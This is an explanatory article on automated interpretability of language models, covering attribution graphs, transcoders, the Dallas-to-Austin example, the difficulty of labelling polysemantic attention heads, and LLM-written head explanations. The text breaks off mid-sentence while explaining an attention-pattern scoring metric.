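# Automated explanation of attention heads, circuits and attribution graphs

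## What is there to explain in a circuit once its parts have been found?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. With language models, researchers usually start by splitting the model into small parts whose activity they can partly interpret, then look for the parts that mattered for a particular behaviour and the connections between them. This subset of the model is called a circuit. A newly found circuit is a diagram of numbered parts, from a few dozen to several thousand, and is nearly unreadable on its own. Someone still has to describe what each part responds to, which parts do the same job, and how they produce the answer together. In automated explanation, a second language model (the explainer model) writes some or all of this description of the first (the subject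 model).

The field's standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model completes with "Austin". A person would get to the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and then from Texas to Austin. The model might do something similar, or it might just have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

### Residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

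A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities.

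Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component that add to the residual stream, move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines how strongly the head attends to each token, and these weights are called the attention pattern. Its OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from those tokens. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", which comes one token after the city's name, so at least one head must carry information about Dallas or Texas forward. A single head can do many unrelated things in different texts, which makes it hard to describe in a few words.

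MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token position separately, using many neurons. Most of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each is active on several unrelated things, so they are hard to label even though they are the obvious parts to choose. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

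### Features and transcoders

To get cleaner parts, researchers train a substitute for the MLP layer, called a transcoder. It takes the vector *h* that enters the MLP and tries to reproduce the vector that comes out, by way of a much longer list of numbers *z*:

```
z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)
MLP output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec
```

The function *f* never returns a negative number, and training pushes most entries of *z* to zero while keeping the reconstruction close. Each entry of *z* is a feature. Because *z* is often at least 32 times longer than *h*, each feature can be active on only a few inputs, and ideally it represents one thing, such as Texas. The better-known sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input. A transcoder approximates the MLP's output from its input, so it replaces a piece of computation, which makes it possible to calculate how one feature affects another.

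*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper on which most later work builds, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the chains of features in the graph. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. However, the per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop. If the model contains this loop, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

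A circuit's parts can be raw neurons instead of learned features. *Circuit Tracing* allows for graphs of neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used them to reproduce one of the cross-layer transcoder case studies. Neurons need no extra training, though they tend to be harder to interpret individually.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are tokens, features and candidate outputs, and its edges show how much one node contributed to another. The first step in building one is to replace the MLP neurons with transcoder features. By itself, this replacement only roughly approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token after the replacement matched the original's on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

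So they correct the replacement model for the prompt at hand. At every layer and token, they compute the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also run the original model once on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and freeze both. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. It is also linear between features, since the attention weights no longer change with the input.

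Linearity makes the edges easy to define. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

```
A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)
```

where *a(s)* is the activation of the source, and *w(s→t)* adds up every linear route from the source's output to the target's input, whether straight along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads. The incoming edges of a feature sum to its total input, the number that decides whether it becomes active. A Texas feature on the Dallas prompt therefore comes with a complete account of what drove it, at least in terms of other nodes.

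The raw graph is far too big to read; even a short prompt can give millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, counting indirect routes. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. With these shares in a matrix *A*, the total over routes of every length is

```
B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
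```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a feature that promotes the word Austin and 40% directly from a Texas feature, and that the Austin-promoting feature gets half of its input from the Texas feature. The Texas feature's influence is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, higher than the Austin-promoting feature's 0.6. The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked nodes until they account for a chosen share of all influence, and prunes edges in a similar way. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues (about 80% of the influence for nodes, 98% for edges) reduce the number of nodes roughly tenfold and edges roughly five-hundredfold.

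How much there is to explain depends heavily on that threshold. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) worked with 1,182 features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used different transcoders, pruned much more heavily, and had 42.

### What frozen attention and error nodes leave out

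Freezing the attention patterns keeps the OV half of each head and drops the QK half. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. Sometimes this hardly matters, but in other cases the graph misses the most interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without showing that a head attends to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the model is asked when World War II ended and picks option B, the graph traces the letter B to a feature for the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

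Researchers are working on this gap. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that show sparse attention units as separate nodes. The examples include Dallas and Austin. For each unit, the interface lists the features at the two token positions that made the unit attend from one position to the other.

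Error nodes leave a different kind of gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can interpret them, so a trace stops when it reaches one. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from. In a 2025 review of the method, researchers from five organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) report that error nodes are often too common for anyone to follow the important circuits. They also call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin on one occasion, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

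An attribution graph normally shows only active features. If an output depends on a feature being inactive because other features suppress it, the graph has no node for that feature unless a researcher adds one.

### The Dallas graph as people annotated it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, opening with the Dallas prompt. They named features by reading the texts that activated them, and merged features with related meanings into supernodes, groups that an analyst treats as a single node because their members play the same role. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features drive "Texas" features, "capital" features drive a group called "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" drive "say Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin, which skips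 Texas, operates at the same time as the two-step path.

Anyone can repeat this on open models with circuit-tracer, a library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, built for the purpose. It computes and prunes attribution graphs, displays them for annotation and runs interventions, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it that May together with a web interface on Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting features. Hanna and colleagues annotated a Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B by hand, and this graph has become the reference against which people compare automatic methods. Birardi and Paulo count 21 pinned features and five named supernodes. The saved link to the graph gives the exact membership:

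| Supernode | Token where its features are active | Features |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 5 |
| state | "state" | 2 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 |

That makes 19 grouped features. The other two stand alone at "is", where one of the Texas features also turns up a second time.

The example is famous for its Texas row. Six features for Texas, from layer 4 to layer 20, are active at the token "Dallas", although the prompt does not contain the word Texas. At the token "is", the Texas information combines with features that promote names of capitals, and the most likely output is Austin.

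Researchers group features into supernodes because models rarely have one feature per role. For the word "Digital" in a made-up organisation's name, Ameisen and colleagues found three active features that responded to the word in different cases and contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the initial D mattered and the three features belonged together, but they might not belong together on a prompt about digital cameras. Grouping therefore depends on the prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues call it "inherently somewhat subjective". As rules of thumb, members of a supernode should promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction.

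The distinction between a Texas feature and a "say Austin" feature matters for labelling. The first represents Texas, while the second raises the probability that the next token is Austin and may be active on unrelated words such as "is" or "in". "Say" features are common in late layers. They are also narrower than their names suggest. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

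Birardi and Paulo give two measures of how much of the computation the five groups cover. Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes, weighted by influence on the output, that comes from grouped features. For the hand-annotated graph, it is 0.70. Replacement is the share of all influence running from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through grouped features, and it is 0.30. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is present, but most of the influence runs outside the groups that people named.

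Patel and colleagues estimate that annotating a full graph takes a researcher one to two hours, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Both take their figures from earlier work rather than timing anyone themselves. Generating a graph on Neuronpedia, by contrast, takes seconds. Users of the site had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025, according to the five-organisation review by Lindsey and colleagues. At one to two hours each, reading them would take between 7,000 and 14,000 hours. In the *Biology* paper, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt.

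### Four tasks for the reader of a graph

Those hours go into four tasks. The analyst writes labels, which are short descriptions of single features or heads, such as "Texas (state)", and decides which features to group into one supernode. The third task is to write a circuit narrative, which describes how the groups combine. For example, Texas and "say a capital" together promote Austin, while a shortcut from Dallas adds to the effect. The fourth is to test whether the model behaves as the labels and the narrative predict.

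It helps to keep these separate because success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Among the labels that Patel and colleagues generated for the Dallas prompt is "capital (economics)", for a feature active on the word "capital" in texts about loans and capital markets. The label describes the feature accurately, but the feature is very unlikely to contribute anything about finance in a prompt about state capitals, so an analyst who copied the label into the narrative would mislead the reader. An analyst could also have five well-chosen groups with good names and still not know which groups act on which.

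Until recently, people did nearly all of this by hand, except for labelling, which had automatic methods before attribution graphs existed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier circuit interpretation as ad hoc and dependent on researchers inspecting many kinds of data. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their output vectors or their connections, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Newer methods cluster features by their measured effects or have a language model sort the labels.

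### How a label is written and scored

The standard method runs the subject model over a large collection of text and saves the passages on which a feature is most active. An explainer model reads a handful of these, with the strongest tokens highlighted, and writes a label. Patel and colleagues use five passages per feature and, to help label "say" features, add a list of the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that an explainer working only from highlighted tokens had labelled "citation numbers". In every passage the token right after the highlighted one was "8", and an explainer that also received the following tokens wrote "say 8". For another feature, apparently one of the four in the "say a capital city" supernode of the Dallas graph, the older method had produced a label that mixed locations,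 political words and code. Given the promoted tokens, the explainer wrote "cities", which is much better but still less specific than the name people chose for the group.

Human labels can be wrong in the same way. On addition problems, researchers can check a feature against every possible pair of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues discovered there that they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The example texts fit both labels. Even so, they generally found human labels more reliable than their automatic pipeline's.

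Two common ways to score a label are simulation and detection. In simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a simulator model reads the label and a passage, without the feature's real activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and around 0 for a useless label. In detection, the model has the easier task of choosing between candidates. Patel and colleagues gave a model one label and ten passages, five of them from the labelled feature, and asked it to pick those five. It got 85.4% right, where guessing would give 50%. In a reversed version, the model saw the evidence for one feature and had to find its label among ten. It succeeded 79.9% of the time, against a chance rate of 10%. These figures come from the features in 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs.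 All the tests measure whether a label fits the texts on which a feature is active, but they don't measure how the feature affects the model's answer on the prompt under study.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers find out what a part does by changing its activity and observing the result. Ablation removes the activity, usually by setting it to zero. Patching replaces the activity with the value it has on another input, such as the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Steering multiplies the activity by some factor, and a negative factor pushes the model away from whatever the feature represents.

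The Dallas experiments mix these. Lindsey and colleagues steered whole supernodes of Claude 3.5 Haiku with negative factors. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it output words that are not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value. In the run they plot, with the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the probability of Austin fell from 44% to 9%, and Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30%.

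These interventions are large. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, and suspect that the features they intervene on capture only part of the mechanism. A swap at ten times the normal strength is good evidence that the model can use these features to choose a capital, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed alongside the shortcut at normal strength.

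The intervention method also limits what the results can show. Constrained patching, which covers scaling a feature as well as replacing it, changes the feature over a range of layers and holds the MLP outputs in that range at values computed beforehand. With attention frozen too, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how the graph defines its edges. If the graph has Dallas driving Texas and Texas driving Austin, inhibiting Dallas is nearly bound to weaken Texas, so the informative test is whether the word "Austin" also becomes less likely.

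Over 20 prompts, the influence the graph assigns to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The match gets worse with distance. One layer after a disturbance, the local replacement model and the real model change in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compound from layer to layer.

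## Why is an attention head harder to describe than a neuron?

A neuron has one activation per token and always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down. To label it, an analyst needs to know which texts activate it and what that vector promotes. Features work in much the same way, so a short phrase like "Texas (state)" can be a good label for one. But a label for the attention head that carries Texas information from "Dallas" to "is" should cover which tokens the head attends from, which it attends to and what it copies, all of which may change from one text to the next.

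### Two positions, two circuits and a softmax

Leaving out a scaling constant and the encoding of token positions, a head computes

```
score(i, j)  = x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i, k))
output(i)    = Σ_j weight(i, j) · W_OV · x_j
```

Here *x_i* is the residual stream at the token the head attends from (the query), and *x_j* is the residual stream at a token it can attend to (the key). The matrices *W_QK* and *W_OV* are the QK and OV circuits described in the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

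An attention score depends jointly on the attending token and the token it attends to, so a list of the tokens that receive the most attention is incomplete without the tokens that attend to them. The list also doesn't show what the head copies, because that depends on a different matrix.

A head's output can vary much more than a neuron's. A neuron writes in only one direction, while a head can write in as many independent directions as its head dimension, which is 64 in the small model Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B.

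The second line of the formula is the softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, so each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a score of 4 and the seven other tokens of the prompt a score of 0. "Dallas" then receives 89% of the attention. If one of the other tokens scored 5 instead, the share for "Dallas" would fall to 26%, although its own score had not changed. By scoring A higher than B, a head can implement a priority rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which an analyst who looks at only one pair of tokens will miss.

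### Several behaviours in one head

A neuron that is active on both Texas and academic citations adds the same vector in either case, so later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. This sharing of work among neurons is called superposition, so a polysemantic neuron always involves it. A head can write information about Texas in one direction and about citations in another, and later layers can read either from that head alone. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HeadVis*, which presents an Anthropic tool for inspecting heads, that heads can be polysemantic with or without superposition, and that any method for splitting them up has to handle both cases.

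Most attention heads seem to be polysemantic, at least in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the model's attention layers, then inspected the ten features most strongly tied to each of its 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate is rough, since ten features may be too few to reveal an abstract rule that unites them.

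The researchers checked one case without the autoencoders. Head 10.2 appeared both to copy digits from earlier in a text (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and to help complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. Ablating it did more damage on each task than ablating any other head in its layer. Testing only the first task would have given good causal evidence for calling it a digit-copying head. As the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablating a polysemantic head shows that it is important but not which function it serves.

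### Breaking an attention score into features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap that frozen attention leaves in attribution graphs with a method called QK attribution. Before the softmax, the score is a product of two residual streams. If a sparse autoencoder expresses each stream as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

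```
score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) · a_g(j) · (v_fᵀ · W_QK · v_g) + bias and error terms
```

Each feature has an activation *a* and a direction *v*. The largest terms in the attention score show which feature at the query token matched which feature at the key token. Similarly, OV attribution pairs features at the attended token with the features that the head writes.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward tended to attend to names in general, and also matched more specifically on features for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the 3–10% of heads most involved. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

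Even a single attention score on one prompt can have several independent causes. With "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" matched features for "the token after Mary", and features for aunts and uncles matched each other. Interactions between these two groups contributed little, so no single pair of directions could describe the head's behavior.

The method explains attention scores but not how they compete with one another, so Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find cases where a head attended to one token mainly because the others scored low. They also caution that the name they give a head describes its role on the prompt under study, and that they don't expect the head to play only that role elsewhere.

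### Four heads in HeadVis

HeadVis is a tool for checking what heads do elsewhere. It displays the texts on which a head attends most strongly, plots the head's internal activations, and runs QK and OV attribution on any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The easiest was an induction head. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, then at the next "Harry" the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the probability of that word. This one matches sounds instead. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The main query feature was for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature was for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the head's QK circuit was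 unusual. The usual score for finding induction heads counts exact repeats of tokens, so it misses matches like this.

Earlier work had described another head, in an early layer, as measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the head also joined the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and the two tokens into which the tokenizer splits a year, attending from "776" back to "1". Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the head's query, key and output activations. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each set of activations. Luger and colleagues consider the clusters only a hint of polysemanticity on their own, but good evidence when combined with the token patterns.

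When Luger and colleagues ran every year from 1000 to 1999 through a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits all 1,000 years in the same way, and both the attention patterns and the attributions had suggested that the head handled all of them. A label covering every year would be right for 987 of the 1,000, and reading examples would not have revealed the 13 exceptions.

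Kamath and colleagues had already found the third head on multiple-choice questions. When the model was asked when World War II ended, it had a "correct answer" feature active at 1945, and the head matched this with a feature for being about to answer. But on general text, none of the examples where the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. In each case, the QK circuit matched a feature marking some content as relevant with a feature for being about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied content from the attended token.

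It is unclear whether this is one behaviour or many that look alike. The features involved in the different tasks don't overlap, and the activations form one continuous cloud with no clusters. But the head's key weights map features that are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, such as "correct answer" and other markers of relevance, close to one another, as if they were interchangeable. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general thing, which is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test. The multiple-choice account also may not hold for other models. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues from attention patterns that the most influential heads in several Llama models can't be relying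 on correct-answer features alone.

The fourth head attends to the odd one out. Its most common query and key tokens are places, with some people and sports teams, which suggests that it connects related names. However, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not to him from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues then tested the head on 185 sentences saying that five cities "are all cities in" a country, when one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

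The head's weights explain this. With averages subtracted, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities in other countries. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities are positively related (+0.17), so the head's weights reverse the sign. Still, many of the head's examples on ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does.

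### Ivory Coast and Zambia

One of those confusing examples shows how misleading tokens can be. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a", a connection between places that isn't apparent from the tokens.

The Zambian feature came from a head in an earlier layer. That head had attended from "a" to Chikumbuso, the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and written Zambian features at "a". The odd-one-out head then read them. Researchers call this K-composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier head wrote at a position as a key.

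Luger and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the country. The attention to "a" was 0.87 with "Ivory Coast", 0.08 with "Zambia", and 0.10 with the Zambian capital, Lusaka. For the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The attention was usually higher when the country didn't match Zambia, as the explanation predicts, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else about Ivory Coast matters too.

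The Dallas prompt has a milder form of the same complication. Earlier layers add Texas features at "Dallas", so a head that attends there may be responding to Texas, to cities or to something else those layers have added. Finding "Dallas" in a list of top tokens wouldn't show which.

### What this means for automatic labels

The standard labelling method, which shows an explainer model the strongest examples, works badly for heads like these. Given the top tokens of the odd-one-out head, an explainer would probably write something like "connects places with related places and people", but the head does the opposite with countries and their cities. Luger and colleagues found the real pattern by noticing one exception and writing new sentences to test it. For the "Ivory" example, they also had to trace another head.

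Labels taken from a single task can describe only a small part of what a head does. This was true of "answer selection" and "line width", even though careful experiments supported both. If an automated system names a head after its role in the graph for one prompt, the name may be accurate for that prompt but wrong when someone reuses it to explain another.

A broader label avoids this error but may be impossible to check. "Attends to relevant content and copies it" fits almost any example of copying, so a grader model would be unlikely to reject it. "Joins the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999" is a much better label, even though it is slightly wrong, because a simple sweep over years shows where it fails. The same trade-off applies whether the explainer writes a sentence or a program that imitates the head.

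### Is the head the right unit?

Some of the difficulty may come from trying to label the whole head. If one head does several jobs, it could be split into parts that are labeled separately. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, writes *W_QK* as a weighted sum of pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. *Beyond Components* (2025) used this approach and found separate directions inside a single head for features including the salience of entities and the start of a sequence.

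Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, automatically labelled the strongest directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head, the labels for one pair of directions concerned festivals and seasonal events, and those for another pair concerned places of origin. The festival labels scored 0.96 and 1.00 at predicting which texts activate the directions, against 0.143 for random guessing. Cho and colleagues don't regard high scores as proof, since the same method can produce plausible labels for random directions. They put more weight on an ablation in which setting the strength of the festival pair to zero disrupted the head's attention between "pumpkin" and "Halloween". Many other directions scored zero, and a singular vector doesn't necessarily correspond to exactly one behaviour.

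Splitting heads won't be enough if a single behaviour is also spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. This can happen in principle, since two heads in a toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread learned to handle five separate attention features. The evidence for real models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. These detect features at the attended token, move each one using a learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and write the result at the destination. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and more features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

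A year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when you view several together. A replacement that fits better with several heads doesn't show that.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a behaviour that at least crosses heads. It splits the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. One pair of pieces produced attention to recent tokens in most heads of a layer, and ablating the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Bushnaq and colleagues call this distributed computation. They reserve "superposition" for layers whose heads jointly perform more computations than there are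 heads, which this example doesn't show. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) counts 38,912 pieces in this small model and lists how well the method scales as an open question.

Other researchers replace the head with learned units. The sparse autoencoders of Kissane and colleagues split the combined output of a layer's heads into features, and people judged about 80% of a sample of the GPT-2 Small features interpretable. These features show what information arrived at a token but not why the heads attended to its source. When Jermyn and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs, they helped less than expected because they were often easy to guess from the features already there. Multi-token transcoders show both where information comes from and where it goes, but they reuse the original attention patterns and so don't explain them.

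Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) goes further and learns new QK circuits. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 smaller Lorsa heads, of which 64 are active at any token. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to several original heads. One that predicts a repeated "you" was split almost equally between two original heads. Automatic labels for Lorsa heads scored about as well as labels for autoencoder features, with 6 of 24 comparisons better, 3 worse and 15 statistically tied. But Lorsa heads share QK circuits in groups of 64, sometimes without any clear connection in meaning, and most Lorsa heads are inactive. The method also treats each layer separately, so it can't find a behaviour that spans layers.

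All three kinds of unit write in a single direction, which makes them easier to label but can split one behaviour across many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for one predicted token, such as "board", though "copies whatever came next last time" would describe them all. Simplifying the QK side in the same way has worked even less well. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features with one query direction and one key direction each, but couldn't match the originals with a reasonable number of active features.

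The right unit may therefore need several dimensions on both sides. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports some success in finding small QK subspaces that people can interpret, including ones for categories of meaning. Luger and colleagues hope most units need only two to six dimensions, but they suspect some may need nearly as many as a whole head. If the answer-selection head is one such unit, splitting it won't make it easier to label.

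## How well can a language model describe what a head does?

Despite these difficulties, several groups have tried to describe whole heads automatically, mostly with language models. Their methods differ mainly in the evidence they give the explainer, which may be texts, attention patterns or the head's weights. This choice limits what a label can cover, because even a capable explainer can't describe a head's copying without evidence of what the head copies.

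### Sentences written from texts

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) made an early attempt to explain heads with GPT-4. A head's output can point in many directions, so they considered one direction at a time. The late MLP layers contain next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match a single token, so that one neuron promotes "as" and another "number". A head helps activate such a neuron when the head's output has a large dot product with the neuron's input weights. The dot product is a single number for each prompt, much like a neuron's activation, and GPT-4 can then explain when it is high.

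They took 40 next-token neurons from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and, for each neuron, kept the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. They kept only heads that were active on 25% to 75% of the 20 prompts, because the others gave GPT-4 too few examples of one kind to compare. GPT-4 read the active and inactive prompts and wrote an explanation. To test the explanation, they gave it to GPT-4 with ten new prompts and asked whether the head would be active on each.

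Some explanations were very good. One head helped activate the "as" neuron on "will be available as early as" but not on "other kinds of work, such as", and GPT-4 described the difference well. Two heads helped activate the "number" neuron in different contexts, one for rankings ("debuted at number one") and one for identification ("passport number").

The average explanation was much weaker, with a mean score of 0.575 for GPT-2 Large. Guessing would give about 0.5, because the score averages the share of GPT-4's "active" answers that were right and the share of its "inactive" answers that were right. Showing GPT-4 10 or 30 prompts instead of 20 changed the mean by no more than 0.01.

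GPT-4 failed to explain heads that respond to repeated phrases. Each active prompt repeats a different phrase, so the prompts have no words in common, and GPT-4 gave only a vague explanation about "a more complex context or multiple ideas". This failure matters because induction heads, which are among the best understood heads, respond to repetition. A newer explainer might detect the repetition, but Neo and colleagues tested only GPT-4.

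They also ablated the heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on other prompts. This difference was statistically clear, but the drops were small. Other heads may have already been doing the same job, or may have taken over after the ablation.

Even a perfect explanation of this kind would cover only one head's effect on one neuron, and only on prompts that already activate the neuron strongly. On the Dallas prompt, we might learn from it that a head helps activate a neuron for "Austin" when the text is about Texas, but not whether the head got this information from the token "Dallas". The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) still used this method to illustrate how researchers generate descriptions of heads.

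### Programs that reproduce attention patterns

An attention pattern is a table of numbers, so a description that runs as code can be checked against every entry. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that take a sentence and return a full matrix of attention weights. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

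They first recorded each head's attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them as token pairs in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. In the example they print, from the first layer of GPT-2, nearly every token attends to itself with a weight close to 1, so the right program is obvious, but most heads are less regular. The explainer, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, could use standard language-processing libraries, so a program can refer to grammar as well as position.

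The explainer could then revise its program once, after seeing the sentences on which the program had done best and worst. The pipeline kept whichever version scored higher on new sentences. Finally, it tested every program in the library on every head and assigned each head the program that fitted best, even if the explainer had written it for a different head. The total cost was about $150, or 9 cents per head.

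The score is called intersection over union (IoU). For real attention weights *A* and predicted weights *Â*,

```
IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)
```

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens. Take a single row in which the head spreads its attention over three tokens as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the program predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3 = 0.54. The program picked the right token and still lost almost half the score.

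Since every row sums to 1, the score depends only on *m*, the share of attention that the program puts in the right place:

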